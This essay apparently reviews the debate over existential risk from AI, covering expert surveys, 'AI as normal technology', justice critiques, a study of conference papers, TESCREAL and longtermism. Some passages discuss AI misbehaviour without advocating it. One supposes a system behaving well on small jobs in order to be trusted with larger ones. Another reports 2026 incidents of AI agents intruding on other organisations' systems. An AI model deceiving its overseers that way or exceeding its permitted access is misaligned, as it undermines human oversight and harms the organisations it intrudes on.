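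The best time to intervene would therefore be before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and then agree not to build it. The danger is hard to recognise because models acquire abilities that their developers didn't predict, and because tools for looking inside a model can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Competition also makes it hard to agree. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter asked for, even though the profits at stake were much smaller then.

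The events of 2026 support this. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, said that the world lacks the tools to slow down together and that the US government should support an international effort to develop them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown after Amodei's essay in September, and that the president's explanation was "whoever wins AI, wins". Checkpoints do exist, but when people reached one in 2026 and said so publicly, development mostly continued.

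### Reckless people or clever machines?

The argument from human frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, starts from ordinary human limits such as ignorance, bias, haste and selfishness, and from the failings of organisations. Designers don't foresee how a system will go wrong, users trust it too much, and regulators listen to the wrong people. If AI can endanger humanity only through such failings, then reducing them will reduce the danger. There are plenty of other reasons to reduce them, so nobody needs to spend much on studying superintelligence. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey put the idea more bluntly in 2023, when he blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Franzen's greater fear of people using AI against one another reflects a similar view.

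People who fear extinction from AI can agree with most of this. Building a superintelligence without knowing how to control it would be extremely reckless, so they can blame the developers and still fear the system itself.

But it doesn't follow that there is little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if every bad decision counts as frailty, then frailty is behind all harm from technology, and the argument becomes trivial. To be useful, the argument has to identify which failings matter, and that may require studying the scenarios it was supposed to make unnecessary to study. Flying became safer in roughly this way. Many crashes involve pilot error, but telling pilots to make fewer mistakes did little for airlines. Investigators worked out how particular mistakes led to particular crashes, and engineers then changed cockpits, alarms and procedures so that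 one mistake would no longer be enough to cause a crash.

Aviation engineers could learn from crashes, but Swoboda and colleagues worry that humanity would get only one chance with a superintelligence. They also note that Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the risk that at least one leading expert must be fundamentally wrong. This gives some reason to doubt a plan that relies on people becoming wiser.

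### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most complete alternative to the extinction story. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform society over decades and that people can stay in control of it throughout. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

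Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on separating what AI can do from how people use it. Researchers discover a method, companies turn it into products, and then other organisations slowly change their habits to use them. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came some forty years later, after owners had redesigned factories around many small motors and reorganised the work to suit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes can kill people, because hospitals and regulators have good reason to be cautious.

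Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the standard argument confuses intelligence with power. People became more powerful over the past few centuries by building tools, not by growing better brains, and they can use AI as a tool for supervising other AI. A system that took instructions literally enough to cause a disaster would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. For these reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences against cyberattacks, to limiting who can build advanced AI.

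AI research may be an exception to slow adoption. A company that wants its own models to do its research doesn't have to protect patients or persuade a hospital board. It owns the computers and can start using a model as soon as it works. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to having models do their research. Criminals don't wait for regulatory approval either. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that experiments still take time, that some knowledge comes only from using a technology in the world, and that defenders will have AI too.

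A harder problem is that a system might do small jobs well in order to be given a large one. Early use would reveal ordinary incompetence, but not this kind of strategic good behaviour. Gradual deployment is an excellent safeguard if early failures reliably reveal dangerous systems, but if they don't, a long record of good service could lead people to trust a system they should have stopped.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with Kokotajlo and others who wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do, and that AI with that ability would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that governments should watch for any company secretly using AI to rapidly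 improve AI. They still disagreed about whether such systems were coming soon, which means much of their dispute is over forecasts of AI capabilities.

### What progress has overtaken

Doubts about what AI can do have held up worst. In 2023 Richards and colleagues observed that AI models were easily fooled and sometimes failed to make basic inferences about cause and effect. They sensibly assumed for the sake of argument that progress would fix this, but many people took such failures as a reason to dismiss the whole subject. The mistakes chatbots made in 2023 are now very weak evidence about the systems that companies are building. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI researcher Shengjia Zhao says the leading laboratories are very close to AI that can outdo even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

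Progress has also weakened one of the checkpoints. Richards and colleagues assumed that people would have to grant an AI access to dangerous infrastructure. But the computer scientist Dawn Song, in another comment on the July statement, reports that the best AI agents can now find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software, so a system with that skill may not need permission.

The physical half of the argument has held up much better. Mines, ports and chip factories still need many people, and a model that can get past a security team's defences can't yet physically replace a turbine. The argument from slow adoption also still holds, because a hospital may take as long to reorganise itself around a brilliant model as around a mediocre one. Khlaaf's complaint about methods and the argument from human frailty never depended on AI being weak.

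It is easy to draw too strong a conclusion, in either direction, from recorded misbehaviour by AI agents. Hendrix refers to several incidents in 2026, including the July breach at Hugging Face, in which agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. These incidents confirm that developers can fail to contain their models.

The incidents don't show a system that has a lasting aim of its own, could defeat a determined effort to shut it down, or could survive without people to run the power stations. The usual story of an AI takeover depends on all three.

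Khlaaf goes further and objects to saying that the models "went rogue". She thinks this credits them with autonomy or intent they don't have, which excuses OpenAI and makes its products look unstoppable. She may be right about intent, but the case for existential risk requires only that a model keep pursuing a result its developers didn't intend, by means they didn't expect, whether or not it wants things as a person does. The incidents are some evidence of this. Everyone would have found years of perfect containment reassuring, so failures of containment must be some reason for concern.

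### What surveys of experts can support

Nobody can calculate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, but people who know the field can be asked for their estimates. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's 2024 survey, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Alexander relies on this survey when he says that over half of researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more. He adds that 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

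The previous survey, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Of the 1,321 who got the most general version of the extinction question, half answered 5 percent or less, but the mean was 16.2 percent, as Kestin and Soares report. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high numbers, with answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent. The rise in the median from 5 percent in 2023 to at least 10 in 2024 needn't mean that many people changed their minds. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of the 2023 respondents had already given at least 10 percent. People answer in round numbers, so a few of them moving from 5 to 10 can double the median.

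Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way the surveys frame the extinction question. Others suspect that frightened researchers are more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that suspicion fairly well. In 2023 the project wrote to about 20,000 authors, offered payment, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 15 percent took part, and 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Grace also found that the median was 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the same as the overall median.

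So campaigners almost certainly did not produce the result, but the same finding makes the number look less informative. If people who can barely remember considering a question give the same answer as everyone else, they may be choosing a figure that shows concern without seeming unreasonable.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models, from 33 developers, to the same question, and warns that these answers are not independent judgments. The models were probably echoing their training data, which includes published polls of experts. A busy researcher filling in a questionnaire could similarly be echoing what they have read.

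People also struggle to express small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction this century as a percentage, the typical answer was a few percent. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of rare events for comparison, the typical answer was less than one in a million. AI researchers are more numerate than the public, but very few have practice estimating the chances of things that have never happened.

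Specialists in existential risk give much higher figures. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leading people in the field gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Alexander cites estimates of 80 percent from Kokotajlo and 10 to 50 percent from Hinton. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an alignment non-profit, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These people have thought about the subject more than almost anyone, but few people devote a career to a danger they consider negligible. It's therefore impossible to say how much of the gap comes from their knowledge and how much from the field attracting people who were already worried.

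Some surveys that appear to support these figures measured something other than existential risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought that under business as usual, 18 of the risks had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. But the study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause financial losses that large. With practical safeguards in place, five risks still exceeded 10 percent, including environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. AI ethics researchers have worked on these subjects for years.

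*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey that found more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher could support that policy because of job losses or cyberattacks, without expecting human extinction.

Grace defends the forecasts in her surveys on two grounds, though she doesn't claim they are very reliable. First, they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. Second, guessing is unavoidable, because a government that chooses between rushing a technology and restraining it is already acting on a guess about the future. Both points are sound. The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but nobody should use them to decide whether the chance is 1 percent or 10.

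### How low should the bar be?

A very uncertain risk can still deserve attention if the outcome is bad enough. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price, who co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show how institutions accept more of the less harmful kind of mistake. An emergency room investigates many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

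Price uses commercial aviation to show how low the acceptable risk should be. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three of those flights end in a serious accident, the rate is about one in 12 million, which Price rounds to one in 10 million. He suggests this as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. The 5 percent risk that AI researchers estimated in 2023 is 500,000 times higher.

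The comparison is loose, because airlines make millions of flights a year and it isn't clear what should count as one flight for AI. It might be a single model, a year of progress, or the whole development of the technology. But the choice matters less than it might seem. If developers released 10,000 models, each with a one in 10 million chance of ending the world, the total risk would be only about 0.1 percent.

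Richards and colleagues think that such reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. They accept that some research on extinction is worthwhile but deny that it should be a global priority. After all, an asteroid could also end civilisation, but governments spend little on that risk because a large strike is so improbable.

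Price answers that the wager is irrelevant because the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in ten from misaligned AI. Astronomers can count craters and track orbits, but Ord's figure for AI is his own judgment. Comparing the argument to Pascal's wager is therefore a good objection if the chance is one in a billion but not if it is a few percent, and the low bar doesn't help us determine which is right.

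Anyone who accepts a low bar for taking existential risk from AI seriously has to apply the same bar to the remedies. An authority powerful enough to stop anyone in the world from building dangerous AI would have some chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### From studying a risk to paying for it

A danger that deserves study doesn't automatically deserve a large budget. This table compares two hypothetical research projects that cost $20 million each. Its figures are invented, except for the world population of 8 billion.

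| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of extinction | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Expected present lives saved | 8,000 | 8 |
| Cost per expected life saved | $2,500 | $2.5 million |

"Expected" means an average over everything that might happen. Project A almost certainly saves nobody, but it has a one in a million chance of saving everybody, and a millionth of 8 billion is 8,000. Charities that distribute malaria nets can save a life for very roughly $5,000, so Project A would be a better use of the money than nets, while Project B would be about 500 times worse. (Counting future generations would make both projects look better by the same factor.)

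Price's rule can't help a funder choose between A and B, because extinction is equally bad in both cases. The expert surveys don't help much either, because they estimate the size of the risk, and a funder needs to know how much a project would reduce it. If AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and nothing could change that, money spent on reducing the risk would be wasted. If the chance were 0.1 percent and a cheap repair would halve it, the repair would be exceptionally good value for money.

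The dispute then depends on whether anyone can tell a project like A from one like B. Researchers know that malaria nets work because they gave nets to some villages before others and counted the deaths. Nobody can run such a trial on civilisation, so if Project A lowered the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4.9999 percent, no observation could confirm it.

Supporters of existential-risk research can try to estimate its value from the top down. Suppose, again with invented figures, that $10 billion of research would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that every dollar helped equally. Then $20 million would lower it by 20 in a million, saving an expected 160,000 lives. But the result depends on the assumed one percentage point. A critic who thought the same $10 billion would achieve only a ten-thousandth of that reduction would get 16 lives by the same arithmetic.

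Even the direction of an effect can be unclear. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, mainly to gain some influence over how it handled safety. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off much of the race that existential-risk researchers now want to slow down. The grant may have made OpenAI more careful, helped to start the race, or made no difference.

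Advocates can fairly answer that governments pay for diplomacy and arms control without trials showing how many wars they prevent. Refusing to fund anything with unmeasurable results would rule out a lot of sensible work. Still, people who ask for money to repair present harms can sometimes measure whether they succeeded, while safety researchers who prevented an existential catastrophe might never know it. Obermeyer's team, for example, could run the corrected hospital algorithm and measure how far the bias had fallen.

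## Whose harms count as a catastrophe?

Existential risk by definition concerns humanity as a whole, so an event can wipe out an entire people without qualifying. In 2017 the Myanmar army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 out of the country. In 2022 Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's ranking algorithms had amplified the hatred that led up to the attacks. Even if the army had killed every Rohingya, that wouldn't have been an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense, because the rest of humanity would have survived.

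This doesn't make the definition wrong. Astronomers can study asteroids big enough to end civilisation without implying that smaller ones are harmless. The category becomes a problem when funders, companies and governments use it to decide which harms deserve an urgent response. Most frontier safety frameworks do this by setting thresholds for loss of control but none for discrimination.

### The most privileged person in the world

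Meredith Whittaker made this objection in a Slate interview, which Belshaw excerpts in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She listed people whom AI already threatens or harms, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argued that if a danger is big enough to care about only when it also reaches the privileged, then threats to everyone else don't matter until "they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

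Existential-risk researchers would reject this description. They think a danger to everybody is worse because it threatens more people, and they don't propose to ignore a harm until it reaches the rich. But Whittaker objects to the threshold's effect in practice, whatever anyone intends. She also objects to who gets a hearing. She told Fast Company that Hinton's warnings after leaving Google were disappointing, because he hadn't supported Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they took real risks much earlier in their careers. When Rolling Stone asked Hinton about the dangers Gebru had described, he answered that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

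In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) turn the objection into a practical demand. They want societies to share AI's benefits and risks fairly as they come to depend on it. Some people suffer because AI treats them badly. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. Others suffer because AI developers have no data about them. In 2018 an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people had no internet access, generated none.

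Jecker and colleagues recommend taking existential risk seriously alongside present harms and other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections. They also want people to consider what humanity would lose by halting AI. Researchers used AI to find two new antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023, that kill some resistant bacteria. The paper's weakness is that they merely assume these other threats, and benefits on a similar scale, are at least as likely as an AI catastrophe. In a shorter version, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), they ask for attention to "AI justice" as well as AI safety.

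### Worst cases seen from the global South

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that what people regard as the worst case depends on their culture. In their own worst case, which is fairly ordinary, governments fail to agree on global rules, so a few rich countries and companies decide how AI works for everyone, and people in Africa or Latin America have to live with the result.

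They expect two injustices to follow. The first is cultural imposition, in which one society forces its customs on another, as colonial powers did. They cite African scholars who worry that gendered chatbots could bring new expectations of women into African communities, much as colonial rule eroded indigenous women's rights. The second, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, happens when people can't make an important part of their experience understood because others control the shared concepts. Fricker's best-known example is women who suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it. Both injustices can happen without anyone intending them, because a country that can't afford to build its own models will use somebody else's, along with the assumptions in them.

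The claim about culture is weak when applied to extinction, since people everywhere have reason to object to everyone dying. It is much stronger for the rest of Bostrom's definition, the loss of humanity's "potential", because cultures disagree about what that potential is. The scenario that worries Gwagwa and Mollema is also close to Ord's third kind of catastrophe. If the domination became permanent, most of humanity would live under an order it had not chosen and could not escape.

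### Race in 69,290 papers

In November 2026 Silva and Serena Oduro tested the justice critique on published research. They start from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued in 2003 that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself. Europeans justified slavery and colonialism by casting Black and Indigenous people as less than human. If Wynter is right, someone can sincerely promise to protect humanity while picturing only some people. Silva and Oduro think AI safety researchers do this when they decide harms to which people count as a catastrophe and which count as merely bias.

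No study could confirm a theory that covers several centuries, but Silva and Oduro drew three expectations from it and said what result would contradict each:

1. Research on racial harm will stay out of the conferences where safety research is growing. This fails if race-focused papers increase there too.
2. Safety researchers will rely on measurements of models. This fails if they use evidence from people, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics researchers do.
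3. Researchers will describe racial harm as bias, even when safety techniques cause it. This fails if they describe it as a safety problem.

They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four conferences cover machine learning, three language technology, and three ethics and society. A DeepSeek language model sorted the papers into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning. In a second pass, it dropped papers for which ethics or safety was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. In the same pass, it recorded what evidence the remaining papers used and whether they mentioned race.

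The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout and numbered 1,213 in 2025, slightly fewer than safety papers. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69, keeping pace with ethics papers overall but not with safety papers. Of the 254 race-focused papers in the collection, 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5 percent of all papers. The four machine-learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published 30.

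The second expectation held as well:

| Share of abstracts that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

The third did too. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, 6 of them just as a feature of a dataset, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 race-focused papers, 3 describe the harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that techniques for making models less toxic harm speakers of African American English, but still presented this as an ethics problem.

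Silva and Oduro were surprised that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), or alignment training.

### How the definitions shape the numbers

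Silva and Oduro gave the DeepSeek model a narrow definition of safety, based on frontier safety frameworks and the field's own research agendas. Their rules classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem. A study of racist chatbots would therefore usually have been left out of the count of safety papers that mention race.

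Silva and Oduro admit that their classification of race research is partly true by construction, and say they rely on three measures that don't depend on it. But one of the three, how often safety papers mention race, does depend on which papers count as safety. The figure of 8 in 2,182 is therefore among the least informative, though it is the easiest to quote. The vocabulary measure is better because the model recorded it separately, although anyone writing about racial harm is likely to use the word "bias", whichever field they think their paper belongs to. The best evidence is where the race-focused papers appeared, because the classifier didn't affect that.

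The finding that safety has overtaken ethics also depends on how safety is defined. About a third of the safety papers in 2025 were about understanding models, which the rules counted as safety even when the work used toy models. Without those papers, safety's share that year would have been about 4.3 percent, well below ethics. A broader definition would have raised it. Silva and Oduro's model labeled as safety only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers that another team had put in that category. Still, a 38-fold increase in papers is too large for these choices to explain.

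Using only abstracts causes other problems. A paper may test whether a model produces racist insults, among many other things, but mention only "harmful content" in its abstract, and the rules didn't count that phrase as harm to people. One of the authors checked papers on which two models disagreed and found that the DeepSeek model had missed abstracts that refer to Black people indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients". Silva and Oduro say their figures describe what researchers in each field choose to put forward, which is fair, but researchers can study something without mentioning it in the abstract.

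Even so, some of the absence is hard to explain away. Only 1.8 percent of AI ethics papers name Black communities, but at that rate about 40 safety papers would too, and none do. One category of safety research, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, explicitly included biased and unfair outputs, yet none of its 91 papers made race a substantial topic.

The count of 28 papers on catastrophic dangers is a problem for both sides of the dispute. The true number is surely higher, because the count uses each paper's main topic and excludes the preprints, workshops and company reports where much of this work appears. But most safety research at these conferences clearly isn't about extinction, which makes it harder to blame the neglect of race on a preoccupation with catastrophe. A simpler explanation is that many safety researchers study models and hardly mention people at all. For example,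 only 2 percent of interpretability abstracts mention harm to anyone.

### Gebru and Torres on the roots of AGI

Silva and Oduro take part of their explanation from Gebru and Torres, who argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what human minds can do, descends from eugenics. The acronym TESCREAL stands for the seven ideologies Gebru and Torres see behind this drive. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Extropians, a group from the 1990s, added plans for uploading minds and settling other planets. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI and want to help bring it about, while cosmists imagine people merging with machines and spreading through space. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

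*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) sets out the claimed descent from eugenics. The first wave of eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its followers encouraged people with traits they admired to have children and tried to stop people they considered unfit from doing so. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to "improve" people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. Gebru and Torres find transhumanist ideas and many of the same people throughout the bundle. They also find the same discriminatory attitudes, including a fixation on IQ, and the same belief that technology will bring either paradise or apocalypse. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have spent enormous sums on them.

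The history of the term "existential risk" gives this some support. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) points out that Bostrom joined the Extropians' mailing list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. On her account, when he coined the term in 2002, he wanted to protect humanity's potential to become posthuman. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he sent to the same mailing list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and said that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it.

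Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. A hospital can test a program that reads X-rays by giving it X-rays, but nobody can draw up a full set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They conclude that such a system is unsafe by design and that engineers should instead build tools with a defined purpose. Many people who fear extinction from AI would agree with most of this argument.

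### Rival groups and shared ancestors

The most common objection to TESCREAL is that it treats enemies as allies. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Police charged a man who had described himself as an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen responded by blaming the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posting a photograph of Charles Manson. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction" and put some of the blame on accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

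Torres regards these as family disputes, since both sides hope to colonise space and build a civilisation that spans galaxies. Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, partly agrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, comparing the bundle to liberal democracy, whose assumptions Republicans and Democrats share so completely that they rarely mention them. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future, and an outsider needs to know this to follow their argument. But people can accept one idea in the bundle without accepting the rest, and Brennan says that some effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

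The bundle is a particularly poor guide to what people want to do about AI, which is the most important practical question. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky also wants to stop, while Andreessen wants to accelerate, yet the label groups Yudkowsky and Andreessen together. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who is not an accelerationist, told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in AI's history. Torres answered that there is good reason to be a bit upset, because the movement is dangerous and often racist.

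A separate objection is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Galton also developed correlation and regression. Researchers now use both to expose racial bias in algorithms, and nobody thinks this makes their results eugenic. Anyone who looks hard enough can find embarrassing ancestors for almost any movement. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their talk of millenarianism to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

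The history of an idea can still suggest where to look for mistakes. If early transhumanists ranked people by intelligence, it is worth checking whether their successors undervalue people who score badly on tests, but that requires evidence of what those successors say and do now. Bostrom's 1996 email is evidence of his views at the time, but not of whether a misaligned AI would resist being switched off.

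### The weight of people not yet born

Longtermism is the part of the bundle that bears most directly on whose harms count. According to Crary (2023), philosophers associated with effective altruism, chiefly Ord and William MacAskill, introduced the word for the view that humanity might either destroy itself or achieve a glorious future, and that protecting that future should be a priority. Their argument starts from the number of people who could live in it. Ord says that neglecting these future people privileges "a tiny minority of humans over the overwhelming majority yet to be born".

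In 2013, Bostrom estimated that at least 10 million billion people could still live on Earth if it stays habitable for a billion years. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. If these future people count, the hypothetical $20 million project that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save an expected 10 million lives instead of 8. At $2 per life, it would be far more cost-effective than malaria nets.

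Critics are alarmed that longtermism would direct resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. Jecker and colleagues say MacAskill concedes that it would, and they quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks, "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" They also argue that longtermists claim to speak for all humanity but are mostly young, white, male graduates in North America and Europe.

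Brennan replies that nearly everyone cares about future people to some extent. Much of the damage from climate change will fall on people who aren't born yet, and few would call it unimportant for that reason. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy also divide their money between present and future people instead of giving everything to the cause with the highest expected value. Something that helps people now, such as preventing a war, usually helps their descendants too.

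However, the climate comparison leaves out the distinction between affecting future people's lives and preventing those people from existing. People will be living on the coasts in 2150 whatever we do about climate change, and we can make their lives better or worse, but extinction would mean nobody lived there. Jecker and colleagues argue that people who never exist aren't wronged by not existing. Longtermists can answer that a world might be worse even if nobody in it has been wronged. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades, and a person can care a great deal about future generations without believing we have a duty to create more of them.

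Jecker and colleagues also appeal to ubuntu, an African ethic that puts relationships and community first. They read it as permitting some partiality towards people alive now, much as a parent may favour family. Under ubuntu, it might be wrong to sacrifice one person to help many strangers. But they also cite an account of African philosophy in which past, present and future generations belong to a single community. This supports protecting descendants, but not maximising their number.

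### Criticism from inside the field

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at existential risk institutes at Oxford and Cambridge when they published "Democratising Risk" in 2021. They think studying human extinction is vital, but that the field has tied this work to a "techno-utopian approach" that few people in the world share. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and the utilitarian view that the best future contains the greatest total wellbeing.

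The definition of existential catastrophe depends on these values. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which includes near-complete control over nature. If people everywhere voted to live comfortably for a million years without colonising space or altering their minds, that could be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction under his definition, even if everyone was content. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study what might kill people separately from which future would be best. They also want the public to have a say in how much risk to accept and what to do about it. Otherwise, a small group that believes the whole future is at stake may come to see emergency powers or mass surveillance as justified.

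Cremer and Kemp said that colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding. Their proposal would meet much of the justice critique without abandoning the study of extinction. But somebody would still have to decide which dangers to study first, and that choice involves values too.

David Thorstad's objections are mathematical. In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that the future could be immensely valuable and asks how much value people would gain by reducing risk now. If every century in which humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* then adds *f* × *v*. This gain does not depend on *r*, so removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly as much as one century of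 survival, however high the risk is.

The first two rows of this table show why. The figures are only illustrations.

| Risk of extinction | Expected centuries left | If this century's risk is halved | If it is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2% in every century | 49 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 20% this century, then 0.01% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

If the risk stays high, humanity will probably go extinct in a later century even if it survives this one. The enormous numbers appear only in the third row, where the risk is high now but soon falls almost to nothing and stays there. Ord and others expect roughly this pattern, and some hope that a well-aligned superintelligence would provide the lasting safety. Thorstad finds little evidence that the risk will fall this way. People who emphasise how dangerous the world is therefore need a strong reason to think it will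 become extremely safe.

In another paper, "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", Thorstad applies similar reasoning to calculations like Bostrom's. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, or 10 million centuries, humanity would have to keep its average risk of extinction to about two in a million per century. A research grant that makes the next few decades slightly safer does not keep the risk that low for millions of centuries. Thorstad adds that such calculations leave out the other dangers humanity would still face, and often assume that the population will be as large as the planet could support.

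### Eight billion people alive now

The simplest reply to critics of longtermism is that concern about human extinction doesn't depend on it. About eight billion people are alive today, and killing them all would be the worst thing that had ever happened even if no one else were ever going to be born. Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that people who think AI might kill them and everyone they know within a few decades don't need longtermist philosophy to care about the risk. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued similarly in 2023 that ordinary government cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing global catastrophes. This reply holds even in Thorstad's least favourable row, where a whole century of human life is still at stake.

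Those eight billion people include every Rohingya refugee, every disabled person and every low-wage worker on Whittaker's list. Most of the eight billion live in Asia and Africa and have had no say in whether companies in California build superintelligence. Concern for the powerless can therefore be a reason to worry about extinction. This answers the charge that fear of extinction must rest on caring more about imaginary people than real ones, and it doesn't depend on Huxley's, Bostrom's or anyone else's view of the posthuman future.

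The reply does depend on timing. If the danger won't arrive until 2150, almost nobody alive today will live to suffer it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked whether the signatories of the extinction statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, and said that industry leaders who believed this should shut down their data centres. In 2026, some people inside the companies do believe the danger is close. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is roughly right, it is alarming even without counting future generations.

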